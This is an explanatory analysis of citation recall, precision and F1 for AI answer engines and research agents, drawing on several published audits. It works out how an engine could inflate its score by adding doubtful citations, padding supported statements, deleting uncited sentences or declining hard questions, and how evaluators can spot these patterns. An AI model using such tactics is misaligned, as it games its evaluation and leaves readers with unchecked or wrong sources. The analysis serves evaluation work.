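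Averaging F1 scores over systems also gives a different result from computing F1 from average recall and precision. Liu and colleagues report a mean F1 of 57.6% across their four engines, but combining the audit's headline recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5% gives 60.9%. Both numbers are correct, and most of the gap is due to YouChat, whose recall was far below its precision.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found the same confusion in research on classifiers, where papers used one name for both formulas. Those formulas average over classes instead of answers, but the algebra is the same. They proved that the gap between the two scores can approach 0.5, and in a simulation with 1,000 random datasets the rank correlation between them was only 0.69. They recommend averaged F1, because the F1 of averages is too high for a system that has high precision and low recall on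 some classes and the reverse on others. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the F1 of averages is harder to interpret, because it multiplies the precision of each class by the recall of every other class.

Powers objects to averaging F1 scores. Averaging recalls gives a recall, and averaging precisions gives a precision, but F1 isn't a proportion of anything, so, as Christen and colleagues put the argument, averaging F1 scores compares apples with pears. That is a good reason to publish the mean recall and precision as well, but not to prefer the F1 of those averages, which is no easier to interpret. Averaged F1 seems the better single number for verifiability, because people read one answer at a time, and good precision in one answer doesn't make up for poor recall in another.

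The evaluator has to state which method they chose. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* describes an informal survey of dozens of machine-learning articles. The articles calculated the F-measure in different ways, and most didn't specify which one they used.

### Answers with no citations

An answer with no citations has a precision of 0/0, which is undefined. Its recall is 0 if it says anything that needs a source. For classifiers, Opitz and Burst set the undefined rate to 0, as do Christen and colleagues. Evaluators of citations can handle it differently, and their choice matters a good deal when a system often cites nothing.

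Suppose a system gives 100 answers. Sixty have a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60, and the other 40 have no citations.

| Treatment of the 40 answers | Mean recall | Mean precision | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision is 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Left out of precision only | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Precision is 1 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Left out altogether | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

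The last row is misleading because it hides the 40 answers that a reader can't check. Setting precision to 1 makes some sense, since an answer without citations contains no bad ones, but it lets a system raise its mean precision by not citing. Setting it to 0 scores the answer as if it had bad citations, when it has none.

Averaged F1 mostly avoids the problem of scoring answers without citations. Their recall is 0, so their F1 is 0 whether their precision counts as 0 or 1, and the system gets 0.41 either way. Only dropping these answers changes the score, again to 0.69. Pooled F1 doesn't need a rule either, because an answer without citations adds nothing to the citation count while its statements still count towards recall. The clearest way to report the results is to leave these answers out of mean precision, give them an F1 of 0, and state how many there were.

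Deng and colleagues calculate precision sentence by sentence, so they face the same problem for single sentences. If a sentence has no citations, their evaluator uses those of the next sentence that has some, or sets precision to 0 if no later sentence does. This allows for the common practice of putting the citations for several sentences at the end of the last one, but it also gives credit for citations that a reader might not connect with the earlier sentence.

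If an answer has citations but none of them helps, recall and precision are both 0 and the F1 formula gives 0/0. Its F1 should be 0, since F1 can't exceed twice the lower rate. If an answer contains nothing that needs a source, such as a refusal, recall is undefined. It makes sense to leave refusals out of the average and publish their number, as Liu and colleagues did. NeevaAI, one of the engines they tested, gave no answer to 22.7% of the queries, compared with under 0.5% for the others. An engine could improve its score by skipping hard questions, though Liu and colleagues didn't find that this happened.

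### Confidence intervals

A different set of questions would have produced a different F1. The usual way to estimate how different is the bootstrap, which treats the questions in the test as a stand-in for all the questions that users might ask:

1. For each question, record the number of statements that need a source, the number fully supported, the number of citations and the number of good citations.
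2. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate F1 for this new set, with the same averaging method and the same rule for answers without citations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

The evaluator has to draw questions rather than statements, because statements in the same answer tend to pass or fail together. Suppose 100 answers have ten statements each and recall is 0.60. Treating the 1,000 statements as independent gives a margin of error of 3.0 points. If the correlation between statements in the same answer is 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the true margin is 5.8 points. If the test has a fixed number of questions of each type, as the 2023 audit did, the evaluator should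 draw within each type to keep the mix the same.

LongBench-Chat has only 50 questions, so its average scores have a wide margin of error. If F1 varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for a score that is often near 0 or 1, the margin on averaged F1 is about 9.7 points. The order of Mistral-Large and GLM-4-9B-chat on this test is therefore uncertain under either averaging method. With the 1,450 queries that Liu and colleagues put to each engine, the margin would be about 1.8 points.

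To compare two systems, the evaluator should give both the same questions and calculate the difference in F1 within each draw. Some questions are hard for every system, and that shared difficulty largely cancels out, so the interval for the difference is usually narrower than the two separate intervals suggest. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the evaluator can't tell from the test which system is better.

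This interval covers only the variation that comes from which questions were in the test. An engine may also answer the same question differently from one day to the next, and an evaluator can include that variation by collecting several answers to each question and resampling those too. A biased judge is a bigger problem, because its errors shift every draw in the same direction. If the evaluator has corrected the score with error rates from a hand-labeled sample, each draw should also resample those labels and recalculate the correction. Otherwise the interval will leave out the uncertainty in those error rates.

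## What happens to the score when an engine cites few or many sources

Leaving most sentences uncited or attaching five links to each changes an engine's citation F1, even when the sources are equally good. The formulas here for the size of that change follow algebraically from Liu and colleagues' definitions and are not experimental findings. They assume that each citation supports either all of its statement or none of it, except where partial support is discussed.

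### Few citations

Suppose that n statements in an answer need a source, k of them have one citation each, and S of those citations support their statement. Recall is S/n and precision is S/k. Putting both into the F1 formula and simplifying gives:

F1 = 2S / (n + k)

If u is citation coverage, k/n, then recall is u × P, and the formula becomes:

F1 = 2uP / (1 + u)

Coverage therefore limits F1. An answer that cites sources for half of its statements can't score above 0.67, even if every citation is perfect. The maximum is 0.86 at 75% coverage and 0.40 at 25%. YouChat's coverage, estimated from its recall and precision, is about 17.5%, which limits its F1 to 0.30.

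The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* includes a sample answer by the model Qwen3 32B on how sports affect society. Nine of its 13 sentences have one citation each. The other four have none, including one that claims Black women are underrepresented in field hockey and golf. Because TREC counts every sentence, the answer's F1 would be 18/22, or 0.82, even if all nine citations fully supported their sentences.

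In one system that Gao and colleagues tested, ChatGPT wrote each answer without seeing any sources, and a search program then attached the single best-matching passage to every statement. With one citation per statement and 100% coverage, recall and precision should be equal. Both were 26.7% on ASQA, 15.5% on ELI5 and 10.0% on QAMPARI, a set of questions that call for lists. These results confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show what happens when an engine leaves some statements uncited.

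The TREC 2024 results are a better test because coverage varied between systems. Thakur and colleagues had only the first citation on each sentence judged, so each sentence counts as having at most one citation. Recall divided by precision should then equal coverage for any judge, because a lenient judge raises both rates in the same proportion. The table compares the human assessors with GPT-4o on the same 22 questions, for five of the 45 systems. The coverage and F1 columns are calculated from the published rates.

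| System | Human precision | Human recall | Implied coverage | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | Implied coverage | F1 from human rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ldilab_gpt_4o | 0.698 | 0.445 | 0.64 | 0.791 | 0.514 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Organizers' GPT-4o baseline | 0.654 | 0.401 | 0.61 | 0.741 | 0.467 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| CIR's GPT-4o-mini system (no reranking) | 0.646 | 0.646 | 1.00 | 0.757 | 0.757 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
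| neurag | 0.644 | 0.397 | 0.62 | 0.735 | 0.458 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Organizers' Command R+ baseline | 0.642 | 0.583 | 0.91 | 0.778 | 0.718 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's precision figures are 9 to 14 points higher than the assessors', but the implied coverage differs by less than two points for every system. The match isn't exact because the published rates are averages over questions.

Coverage also changes the ranking. The first system in the table came fifth of 45 on precision but would come 13th on F1. The GPT-4o baseline and the GPT-4o-mini system have nearly the same precision, so the 15-point gap in their F1 comes almost entirely from coverage.

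A reader might still get more out of the GPT-4o baseline. It wrote about 14.2 sentences per answer, and the GPT-4o-mini system wrote 7.1. Multiplying length by recall gives roughly 5.7 supported sentences per answer for the baseline and 4.6 for the other system, counting partial support as half. The baseline also wrote many more unsupported sentences. F1 doesn't reflect these differences in quantity because it depends only on proportions.

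### When a doubtful citation raises the score

Suppose an engine has left a statement uncited but has found a page that might support it. Adding the citation raises k by one, and it raises S by one only if the page does support the statement. If the chance of that is q, expected F1 becomes 2(S + q) / (n + k + 1). This is higher than the current F1 whenever:

q > S / (n + k)

The right-hand side is half the current F1, so adding a citation to an uncited statement raises expected F1 if the citation's chance of being right is higher than that.

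An answer with ten statements, six of them cited and five supported, has an F1 of 10/16, or 0.625, so the break-even chance for citing a seventh statement is about 31%. A citation with a 40% chance of being right is more likely to be wrong than right, but adding it raises expected F1 to 0.635. Expected recall rises from 0.50 to 0.54, while expected precision falls from 0.83 to 0.77.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved a matching result for classifiers in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Given the probability that each item belongs to a class, a classifier maximizes F1 by accepting every item whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. A classifier's F1 is twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by the sum of the number of items in the class and the number accepted. The single-citation formula has the same form, with statements in place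 of items in the class and citations in place of accepted items.

Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold is never above 50%, and is often far below. For example, an engine might have one possible source for each of ten statements, with a 95, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10% chance of supporting them. If the engine cites only the five best sources, its expected F1 is 0.527 and its expected precision is 0.79. Citing eight gives the highest expected F1, 0.572, although expected precision falls to 0.64 and the eighth citation has a 70% chance of being wrong. Citing all ten lowers expected F1 to 0.545.

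Another theorem by Lipton and colleagues shows that a classifier with no information maximizes expected F1 by accepting every item, so an engine that can't tell its good sources from its bad ones maximizes its expected score by citing everything. If each of ten citations has a 10% chance of being right, a single citation gives an expected F1 of 0.02 and all ten give 0.10. Lipton and colleagues were assigning 26,853 subject labels to medical articles, where a program that maximizes F1 can apply rare labels often because it has no information about them. They considered this "far from desirable", and it is no better for citations, because a reader who doesn't open the links sees a fully sourced answer in which nine of the ten citations are wrong.

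The break-even chance also depends on the rest of the answer. Adding a citation with a 30% chance of being right raises the expected score of an answer with an F1 of 0.40 but lowers the expected score of an answer with an F1 of 0.80. If the evaluator averages F1 over answers, each answer has its own break-even chance. If the evaluator pools all the statements and citations, the break-even chance for every answer is half the pooled F1.

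An evaluator can move the threshold by changing β. For single citations, the break-even chance under F-beta is S / (β²n + k). In the ten-statement answer above, it is 59% at β = 0.5 and 11% at β = 2. A higher β therefore rewards guessing more, so an evaluator who raises it should publish precision next to the score.

*DR Tulu* and *DEEPRUBRIC* calculate F1 for each claim and then average over claims, which reduces the break-even chance to zero. A factual claim gets an F1 of 0 whether it has no citation or a useless one, so adding a doubtful source to an uncited claim can raise the score but not lower it. As a training reward, this score gives the model no reason to leave out a doubtful citation. *DR Tulu* adds a separate reward for citing sources that exist in the model's search results, but a real page that doesn't support the claim also earns that reward.

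### Many citations

Now suppose that every statement has m citations, and exactly one of them supports it. Recall is 1, precision is 1/m, and:

F1 = 2 / (m + 1)

The score falls to 0.67 with two citations per statement, 0.50 with three and 0.18 with ten. An answer that cites one statement in ten correctly and leaves the rest uncited also scores 0.18, although a patient reader could check every statement in the answer with ten citations per statement and only a tenth of the statements in this one.

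TREC 2024 allowed up to 20 citations per sentence. If the assessors had judged them all, one good citation among 20 would give an F1 of about 0.10. But they judged only the first, so an answer would score 1 if the first citation on every sentence was good.

An engine that adds citations doesn't usually add only bad ones. Suppose each citation independently has a chance p of supporting its statement. Expected precision stays at p however many citations the engine adds, but the chance that at least one of them works rises:

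R = 1 − (1 − p)^m

As m grows, recall approaches 1 and F1 climbs towards 2p / (1 + p). The table gives F1 calculated from the expected rates.

| Citations per statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is good | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Each has a 20% chance | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Each has a 50% chance | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Each has an 80% chance | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
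| Chances of 80, 50, 20, 10 and 10% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

If every citation has the same chance of being right, adding more always raises the score, though by less each time. In the last row, the engine cites its best source first and then works down the list, and F1 falls from the second citation on. After a first citation with an 80% chance of being right, the second needs at least a 61% chance to raise the score. At the same F1, a citation added to a statement that has none would break even at 40%.

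Most models seem to be closer to the last row. In *Citation Failure*, Jan Buchmann and Iryna Gurevych tested 18 language models on questions with known evidence and measured the precision of each citation in order. Precision fell from the first citation to the last for most models, but the GPT models had high precision on every citation. Adding citations is therefore likely to lower a typical model's score more than the constant-chance rows show, and TREC's practice of judging only the first citation probably overstates the precision of systems that cite several sources.

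Assuming that citations are independent can also inflate the score. If two cited pages copy the same text, either both support the statement or neither does, so the second adds nothing to recall. If this is true of all of a statement's citations, F1 stays at p however many there are. With p at 50% and three citations, F1 would be between 0.50, if the citations are fully dependent, and 0.64, if they are independent.

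The single-sentence results in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* allow a rough check of whether citations succeed or fail independently. If they did, about nine citations per statement, each with a 30 to 39% chance of being good, would give an F1 of 0.46 to 0.56. Llama-70B scored 0.372. This gap is only weak evidence that sentences cited together often fail together, because the paper averages F1 over statements, which tends to give a lower figure, and its precision measure requires only that citations be relevant.

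Some statements need more than one source. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of asking for the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004, so the answer is fully supported only if the model cites both. On questions like this, models tended to cite too few documents, and they were more likely to miss those needed for the earlier reasoning steps than the one containing the answer.

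Citing only part of the evidence a statement needs can result in a lower F1 than citing nothing. Suppose one of the uncited statements in the earlier ten-statement answer, which had an F1 of 0.625, needs two sources. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, citing only one lowers F1 to 0.59 because partial support earns no credit, while citing both raises it to 0.71. If the first source is certain to provide its part of the support, citing both is worthwhile only if the second has at least a 44% chance of completing it.

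### Evidence from real models

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared deep research agents, which search many pages and write long reports, and found that agents that cited more had lower factual accuracy. OpenAI's models gave the most citations, with 1,272 from GPT-5 Mini alone, but scored 39 to 59% on the paper's fact check. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% and Claude Haiku 4.5 69%. The suggested explanation is that a model drawing on more passages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which passage.

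The agents differed in much more than the number of citations, so the comparison doesn't show that citing less would make any of them more accurate. Claude's models also completed only 83 to 97% of the tasks, while OpenAI's completed all of them. Higher accuracy wouldn't guarantee a higher F1 either. If these scores were citation precision and each cited statement had one citation, an agent with 77% precision would need to cite sources for 62% of its statements to match the F1 of an agent with 59% precision that cited sources for all of them.

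An experiment by Qian and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of citations because it kept the text of the answers the same. They trained a version of Mistral-7B, which they call a refiner, to reread each statement, add missing citations and remove irrelevant ones. The table shows three of their results under ALCE's rule, in percent.

| Model and test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after | F1 before | F1 after |
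|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, WebGLM-QA | 27.9 | 49.0 | 54.2 | 77.3 | 36.8 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4-9B (fine-tuned), ASQA | 61.6 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 72.2 | 49.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2-7B (fine-tuned), WebGLM-QA | 77.5 | 73.0 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 79.0 | 79.6 |

Llama-2-7B gained a lot on both precision and recall, while most of GLM-4-9B's gain was in precision. After refining, about 4.5 fewer of Qwen2-7B's statements in every hundred were fully supported, but its F1 rose by 0.7 points because precision improved by more than recall fell. At β = 2, its score would have fallen from 78.1 to 75.5. Whether the refiner improved Qwen2-7B's answers depends on whether a reader prefers fewer useless links or more fully supported statements.

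The refiner learned from labels produced by the same entailment model that scored it, which could have inflated the gains. Qian and colleagues therefore rescored two models' answers with GPT-3.5 as the judge and again found an improvement. Since the refiner both adds and removes citations, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of either change alone. A cleaner test would keep the text fixed, vary the maximum number of citations per statement, and judge every citation.

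### Padding statements that already have support

As with the museum answer, adding good citations to a statement that already has one can raise F1 without making any more of the answer checkable. Suppose an answer has three statements. The first has a good citation, the second has a bad one, and the third has none. Recall is 1/3, precision is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. If the engine adds three more good citations to the first statement, precision rises to 4/5 and F1 to 0.47, but recall stays at 1/3 because the second and third statements are still unsupported.

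With enough padding, precision approaches 1 and F1 approaches 2R / (1 + R), which is 0.50 in this example. An engine with poor precision can gain the most, because each good extra citation makes the bad ones a smaller share of the total. An engine with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.60 could raise its F1 only from 0.72 to 0.75.

Padding also raises F1 under ALCE's rule, and ALCE's limit of three citations per statement does little to prevent it. Adding two citations to the first statement would be enough to raise F1 to 0.46. Such limits are more useful for saving readers effort, since research described by Schreieder and colleagues found that a second citation adds nothing to readers' trust. Schreieder and colleagues also found that 64% of the studies they reviewed allowed several citations per claim, which makes padding possible in most of those studies.

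Averaging precision by statement removes the gain from padding. The evaluator calculates the share of good citations for each cited statement, then takes the mean. In the padded answer, the first statement gets 4/4 and the second 0/1, so precision is still 1/2 and F1 is still 0.40. Calculating F1 for each claim, as *DR Tulu* and *DEEPRUBRIC* do, has the same effect.

Averaging precision by statement reduces the penalty for piling up bad citations. If the second statement had ten bad citations instead of one, ordinary precision would fall to 1/11 and F1 to 0.14. With averaging by statement, F1 would stay at 0.40, because that statement's precision is zero either way. The evaluator could use the average by statement and report the total number of useless citations alongside it.

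Average precision should leave out uncited statements. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives them a precision of 1, which is harmless there because a factual claim without a citation still gets an F1 of 0. But if an evaluator averaged those precisions before combining precision with recall, the unpadded answer would get a precision of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.44. Removing its one bad citation would then raise precision to 1 and F1 to 0.50.

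### Deleting uncited sentences

An engine can also raise its score by leaving out unsupported statements. In the single-citation formula, deleting an uncited statement lowers n without changing S or k, so F1 rises as long as at least one statement has support. The answer with ten statements, six citations and five supported statements scores 0.625. Without its four uncited statements, it scores 10/12, or 0.83. Deleting the wrongly cited statement as well raises F1 to 1, although the answer still contains the same five supported statements.

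The GPT-4o baseline from TREC 2024 would also score higher if it dropped its uncited sentences, without finding any new sources. Its recall would rise to equal its precision, and its F1 would go from 0.50 to about 0.65, level with the GPT-4o-mini system.

An engine that maximizes F1 often scores higher by deleting an uncited statement than by adding a doubtful citation to it. In the ten-statement answer, deleting one uncited statement gives an F1 of 10/15, or 0.67, while adding a citation with a 40% chance of being right gives an expected F1 of 0.635. Citing beats deleting only if the citation's chance of being right is higher than the F1 after deletion. Applied repeatedly, this rule reduces the answer to the statements the engine can support with the most confidence, or even to a single statement.

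Deleting uncited sentences helps the reader if they are made up, but makes the answer less helpful if they are true and useful. Citation F1 doesn't distinguish between these cases, so an evaluator needs a separate measure of what the answer covers.

Gao and colleagues built ALCE with this in mind. They tested two shortcuts: using the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself, and using only its first two sentences. Both got almost perfect citation scores. The first failed ALCE's fluency test because it was unnaturally long, and the second scored poorly for correctness because it covered too little. TREC 2025 also scored answers on how many essential facts they included, separately from citation support, so an engine that cut its answer to a few easily supported sentences would lose points.

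### Signs in a results table

Readers can detect most of these patterns from recall, precision and a few counts. The last three rows compare two versions of the same engine on the same questions.

| Pattern | Recall and precision | Counts to check |
|---|---|---|
| Few citations, mostly good | Recall well below precision | Low coverage |
| One citation on every statement | Recall equals precision | Coverage of 100%, one citation per statement |
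| Many useless citations | Recall above precision | Several citations per statement |
| Doubtful citations added | Recall up, precision down | Higher coverage |
| Padding | Precision up, recall unchanged | More citations per statement, same coverage |
| Uncited sentences deleted | Recall up, precision unchanged | Fewer statements per answer |

Recall above precision is the clearest sign that an engine gives some statements several citations, some of which earn no credit. If every statement had at most one citation, recall couldn't exceed precision. Fine-tuned GLM-4-9B had 61.6% recall and 41.8% precision before refining. The inference fails under rules like *LongCite*'s, which give uncited transitions full recall.

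Recall below precision is harder to interpret because either low coverage or padding can cause it. In Gao and colleagues' results for ASQA, LLaMA-13B had a recall of 10.6% and a precision of 15.4%. They found that the original LLaMA models often cited the wrong source or didn't cite at all. Without the coverage figure, the two rates can't show how much each problem contributed.

A rise in F1 between two versions of an engine needs the same check. If the number of supported statements per answer has also risen, readers can check more. If it hasn't, the gain may come from fewer useless links, which saves readers time, or from padding or deletion. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by publishing four averages per answer: statements that need a source, statements with a citation, statements with full support, and citations.

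## Comparing answer engines by citation F1

Liu and colleagues put the same 1,450 questions to four engines, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, in February and March 2023. They saved each engine's first complete answer. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which didn't give in-line citations at the time. The products have changed so much since then that the results are out of date, but they are still useful because they give precision, recall and F1 for rival commercial engines scored by the same rule. None of the later audits described below does this.

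| Engine | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 70.9% |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 70.6% |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 69.8% |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 18.9% |

YouChat left most of its statements uncited, and its citations fully supported only one statement in nine. F1 makes this problem obvious. Precision alone would have made YouChat look slightly worse than the others, since its precision was only about 8 points below NeevaAI's.

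F1 is much less informative about the other three. Their scores lie within 1.1 points of each other, less than the margin of error of roughly 1.8 points for a test of this size. Yet Bing Chat's precision was about 17 points higher than that of the other two, and its recall was 9 or 10 points lower. About 10% of Bing Chat's citations were no help, compared with 27% of perplexity.ai's. However, 41% of Bing Chat's statements lacked full support, compared with 31% of perplexity.ai's.

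### Changing the weight on recall

F-beta separates the three engines, because a β below 1 favors precision and a β above 1 favors recall. These scores use the published rates:

| Engine | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.4 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| perplexity.ai | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| NeevaAI | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| YouChat | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

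Bing Chat leads by 9 points at β = 0.5 and is last of the three at β = 2. It falls behind perplexity.ai at a β of about 1.02, just above the β = 1 of ordinary F1, and behind NeevaAI at about 1.10. Perplexity.ai scores higher than NeevaAI at every β because it did slightly better on both rates.

If the engines average 1.5 citations per statement, the column for β = 1.4 suits an evaluator who thinks an unsupported statement is as bad as three useless citations. In that column, Bing Chat trails perplexity.ai by 4 points. Perplexity.ai has an advantage for someone who has to check a whole answer. Someone who opens only a few links and wants each to support the statement it is cited for has reason to prefer Bing Chat, although the annotators found its answers the least useful.

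### How the questions change the ranking

The questions came from 12 sets. Five sets had 150 questions each: essay questions from the entrance exam of Oxford's All Souls College, debate topics written by a language model, old posts from the Reddit forum ELI5, new posts from the same forum, and how-to queries based on WikiHow articles. The other seven had 100 each and came from NaturalQuestions, a collection of past Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. These seven differ in whether the answer is in a list, a table or a paragraph, and whether a short answer also exists.

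Liu and colleagues tried to keep the engines from finding ready-made answers. They sent ELI5 questions to the engines as soon as people posted them, before search engines could index the threads. They also turned WikiHow titles into keywords, such as "cut avocado", because the original titles produced answers that mostly copied or paraphrased WikiHow.

F1 for each set, in percent:

| Questions | Bing Chat | perplexity.ai | NeevaAI | YouChat |
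|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Souls essays | 68.4 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 6.0 |
| Debate topics | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.0 | 7.2 |
| ELI5, old posts | 71.1 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 5.6 |
| ELI5, new posts | 71.0 | 62.0 | 67.1 | 8.5 |
| How-to queries | 65.4 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 20.7 |
| Google, list, short answer | 79.9 | 83.7 | 73.1 | 32.2 |
| Google, list, no short answer | 71.4 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 26.2 |
| Google, table, short answer | 74.1 | 77.8 | 68.3 | 41.5 |
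| Google, table, no short answer | 64.2 | 66.7 | 64.6 | 19.2 |
| Google, paragraph, short answer | 81.2 | 84.3 | 74.2 | 44.6 |
| Google, paragraph, no short answer | 76.8 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 32.9 |
| Google, no answer in Wikipedia | 73.6 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 27.4 |

Bing Chat beats perplexity.ai on the first five sets and loses on the seven Google sets. On the first five, perplexity.ai has the lowest average of the three leading engines, at 66.3, compared with 69.1 for Bing Chat and 68.6 for NeevaAI. On the Google sets it has the highest, at 77.0, compared with 74.5 for Bing Chat and 70.0 for NeevaAI. An evaluator could therefore change which engine ranks first by choosing different questions. The overall tie depends on the audit having about as many questions from the first five sets as from the Google sets.

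On the essay questions, perplexity.ai's precision fell to 61.7% while Bing Chat's stayed at 88.8%. On the how-to queries, Bing Chat still had the higher precision, but its recall was 50.7%, against 74.6% for perplexity.ai. Liu and colleagues suspect that recall depends on whether an engine finds pages that directly answer the question, and such pages are rare for essay topics. That may explain why average recall was lowest on the essays, but not why Bing Chat's recall was lower on how-to queries than on essays.

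The choice of β can change which engine leads on a given type of question. At β = 0.5, Bing Chat leads perplexity.ai on how-to queries by 0.79 to 0.77, and at β = 2, perplexity.ai leads on essays by 0.63 to 0.60. Results for single question sets are also less certain than the totals. If F1 varies between answers as much as assumed for the 1.8-point margin of error, the margin for 150 questions is about 5.6 points. Bing Chat's 6-point F1 lead on essays is therefore less certain than perplexity.ai's 11-point lead on how-to queries.

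### Engines that decline to answer

NeevaAI declined 22.7% of the questions and the other engines almost none, so its F1 covers a different set of questions from theirs, which could affect a close comparison. Suppose perplexity.ai had an F1 of 0.55 on the questions NeevaAI declined. If we treat F1 as a simple average over questions, perplexity.ai would have scored about 0.75 on the rest, and its lead over NeevaAI on those questions would be 5 points instead of 1. If it had scored 0.85 on the declined questions, it would have scored 0.66 on the rest, and NeevaAI would lead by 3 points.

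Counting each refusal as zero would cut NeevaAI's score to about 54%. This scoring makes sense for a user who needs an answer, but it is harsh on an engine that showed its answers alongside ordinary search results, since the user still had those links. It is better to compare the engines on the questions they all answered and publish the share that each one answered. The audit's annotations are public, so anyone can do this for the 2023 engines.

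Google's AI Overviews raise the same problem on a larger scale. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries and got an overview for only 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Google says it shows overviews where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". A score for the overviews therefore covers only the queries Google chose to answer, and a rival that answered every query would be scored on a harder set.

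Research agents can also fail to produce a report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, the open-weight model Pixtral Large passed 51.4% of the fact checks on its citations, compared with 47.7% for GPT-5.4. But Pixtral Large produced a valid cited report for only 16.7% of the queries, while GPT-5.4 did so for all of them. Pixtral Large's 51.4% may come from very few reports. The paper mentions 130 queries, but every success rate it reports is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and 16.7% of 130 isn't a whole number. If each model had 30 queries, Pixtral Large produced only five valid reports.

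### Audits that score citations one at a time

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 measure something close to citation precision but not recall. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, gave research agents 100 tasks from 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, listed each pair of a statement and a cited page, merged duplicates, and judged whether the page supported the statement. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) gives the formulas for the benchmark's two measures:

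citation accuracy = average over tasks of (supported pairs / all pairs)

effective citations = (supported pairs in all tasks) / (number of tasks)

The last column of this table follows approximately from the other two.

| Research agent | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per task | Unsupported citations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | 2 |
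| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 12 |

The number of supported citations is useful alongside F1, because F1 doesn't reflect quantity. Gemini's reports had more than three times as many supported citations as Perplexity's, and about seven times as many unsupported ones.

Neither measure counts the statements that had no citation. Perplexity's reports had about 35 pairs each. If those were the only statements that needed a source, with one citation each, F1 would be about 0.90. If each report contained 100 such statements, F1 would be 2 × 31.3 / (100 + 34.6), or about 0.46. An agent that left most statements uncited, as YouChat did, could therefore still get a high citation accuracy.

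*Cited but Not Verified* has the same gap, partly because of how it assigns citations. The paper's software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so the results don't show which sentences lacked their own citation. Each citation then goes through three checks: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the facts. GPT-5.4's citations passed these checks 100%, 93.7% and 47.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5's passed 98.7%, 95.7% and 76.8% of the time. The two models were almost equal on the first two checks and differed mainly on the third.

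The paper also shows how much an agent's settings affect its results. The researchers tested two models with limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls, such as web searches, per report. With a limit of 2, GPT-5.4 passed 78.6% of the fact checks and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80.0%. With a limit of 150, they passed 16.7% and 57.9%, respectively. The gap grew from about 1 percentage point to 41, so a comparison of these models means little unless it states the tool-call limit.

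Ranking high on a benchmark doesn't guarantee good recall either. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied the three open-source systems that topped the *DeepResearch Bench* leaderboard in May 2026. In each system, several agents search and take notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. The researchers sampled sentences that needed a source and checked each agent's output against the material it had received. The orchestrator made a mistake in 17% of its sentences in MS-Agent, 31% in Nvidia's AI-Q and 92.5% in TrajectoryKit. It had written something its material didn't support, relied on uncited material or failed to pass on the necessary citations.

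These percentages show that many errors are introduced after the search, but they aren't the share of the final report that lacks support, because the material could already contain errors. When Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it source excerpts instead of another agent's notes, recall rose by 5 points and precision by 3 to 7.

### Audits that check statements against every source

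In other audits, a statement counts as supported if any of the answer's sources supports it, even if the statement cites a different one. This standard is easier to meet than citation recall. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and had the language model Grok 4.1 Fast check each claim against the text of all the pages its overview cited, typically about eight. They collected the data between March 13 and April 21, 2026.

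They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages contradicted one another. In about 42% of the overviews, every claim was supported.

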